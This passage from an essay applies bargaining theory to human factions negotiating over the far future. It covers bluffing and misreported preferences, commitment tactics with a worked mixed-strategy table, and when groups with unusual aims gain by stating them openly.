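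People may bluff even when honesty would serve them better. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) describes an experiment in which two people bargained by making simultaneous offers and received a bonus if they settled. When the bonus was large enough, a truthful offer was the best strategy whatever the other person did, yet participants kept shading their offers in their own favour. If negotiators do the same in talks about the future, institutions that reward honesty may not be enough to make them honest.

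### When the result changes

The equal split depends on what claims the parties may make. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, drops the assumption that they have to appear risk-averse, and supposes that a coin toss gives everything to one of them if their claims leave too little room for Nash's method. With one square-root party and one linear party, any division that gives the square-root party between a quarter and a half can then be stable. The coin toss is worth as much as a certain quarter to the square-root party and a certain half to the linear party, so neither will accept less than that.

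Within that range, whoever can commit to a claim first has the advantage. Gómez also finds that both parties may demand so much that they end up with the coin toss. Honestly stating modest wants is therefore not always a mistake, but a party who does so may have to rely on skill or timing to get a good division.

Bargains over several kinds of goods are less vulnerable to bluffing. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that two people who misstate their wants when dividing several goods can still reach the division they would get in a market where they started with equal incomes and traded according to their true wants. In such a market, a moderate who cares only about the Milky Way could spend his whole income on it and leave the other galaxies to the optimiser, so a bargain could produce the same split even if neither is honest.

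The parties might also reach a worse outcome. Kıbrıs extends the analysis to shared goods, such as a public project that all the parties help pay for. If each party strongly prefers having some of both private and shared goods, certain kinds of misreporting lead to an arrangement in which each pays according to how much she really values the project. He also gives a two-person example in which this condition fails and the result is wasteful. People who want to fund a moral public good together therefore can't assume that their exaggerations will cancel out.

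### Gaining strength by giving up choices

A negotiator can also gain by making herself unable to compromise. If the other side knows she can't retreat, it has to give way or lose the agreement. As Schelling put it, "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school and then repeatedly seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

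A leader might tell her followers that accepting less than 60% of the galaxies would betray everything they believe in. If they would remove her for accepting less, her rival has to offer 60% or go without a deal. Moral conviction suits this tactic because a person who calls her demand sacred seems unable to bargain it away. She may also come to believe what she says, as people do with other views they profess.

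The danger is that both sides will do it. Suppose two linear factions decide separately whether to commit themselves. If neither does, they split the galaxies equally. If one does, it gets what it demanded, and if both do, there is no agreement and both get nothing. When neither can predict the other's choice, there is a stable pattern in which each commits just often enough to leave the other indifferent:

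| Share each faction can demand | How often each commits | Chance of no agreement | Expected value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |

Being able to commit to extreme demands leaves both factions much worse off. If they foresaw this, they would have reason to ban such commitments before either made one. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a leader's promise to her own followers looks much like ordinary politics.

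Leaders may also face outsiders who reward them for sounding moderate and followers who reward them for sounding firm. An optimiser could then make vague, reassuring statements in public while privately promising her supporters that she will never give up the galaxies. If her rivals hear about that promise, they have reason to discount everything else she says.

### When to state unusual aims openly

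No known study tests how these pressures affect decisions about the far future, so applying the bargaining theorems and the $100 experiments to those decisions is an inference. How candid people should be about their aims is partly a matter of judgement.

Openness helps most when the parties want different things. The environmentalists who want the Earth and the utilitarians who want distant galaxies can make their deal only if each group knows what the other wants. A utilitarian who claimed to care mainly about the Earth would be competing with the environmentalists for the one planet they won't compromise on. Openness also makes it easier for others with the same aim to speak up, as in Kuran's theory. And it exposes the aim to criticism, so if the utilitarian is wrong about what is best, she is more likely to find out before anything becomes permanent.

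Openness is risky when others can punish or forbid the aim. In the example of the optimiser and the moderate, she gets two-thirds if she is honest and half if she pretends to have his values, provided that he tells the truth. Suppose honesty also brings a chance *r* that a majority bans her plans and leaves her with nothing. She does better by being honest when

(1 − *r*) × 2/3 > 1/2,

which means that *r* has to be below 25%. If a pretence has a 20% chance of coming to light and destroying the agreement, its value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and honesty is better as long as *r* is below 40%. Someone who belongs to a small and unpopular group may face a higher risk than that and have good reason to stay quiet.

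The order of events therefore matters. If the parties first agree to protect minorities, people with unusual aims can describe them at less risk. A trusted mediator could also collect confidential statements and reveal only the trades that would benefit everyone, though this wouldn't stop contented people from overstating their demands. If the parties settle everything before anyone dares to state unusual aims, the treaty will reflect what was respectable at the time, and people with other aims can gain from honesty later only if the terms can still be changed.
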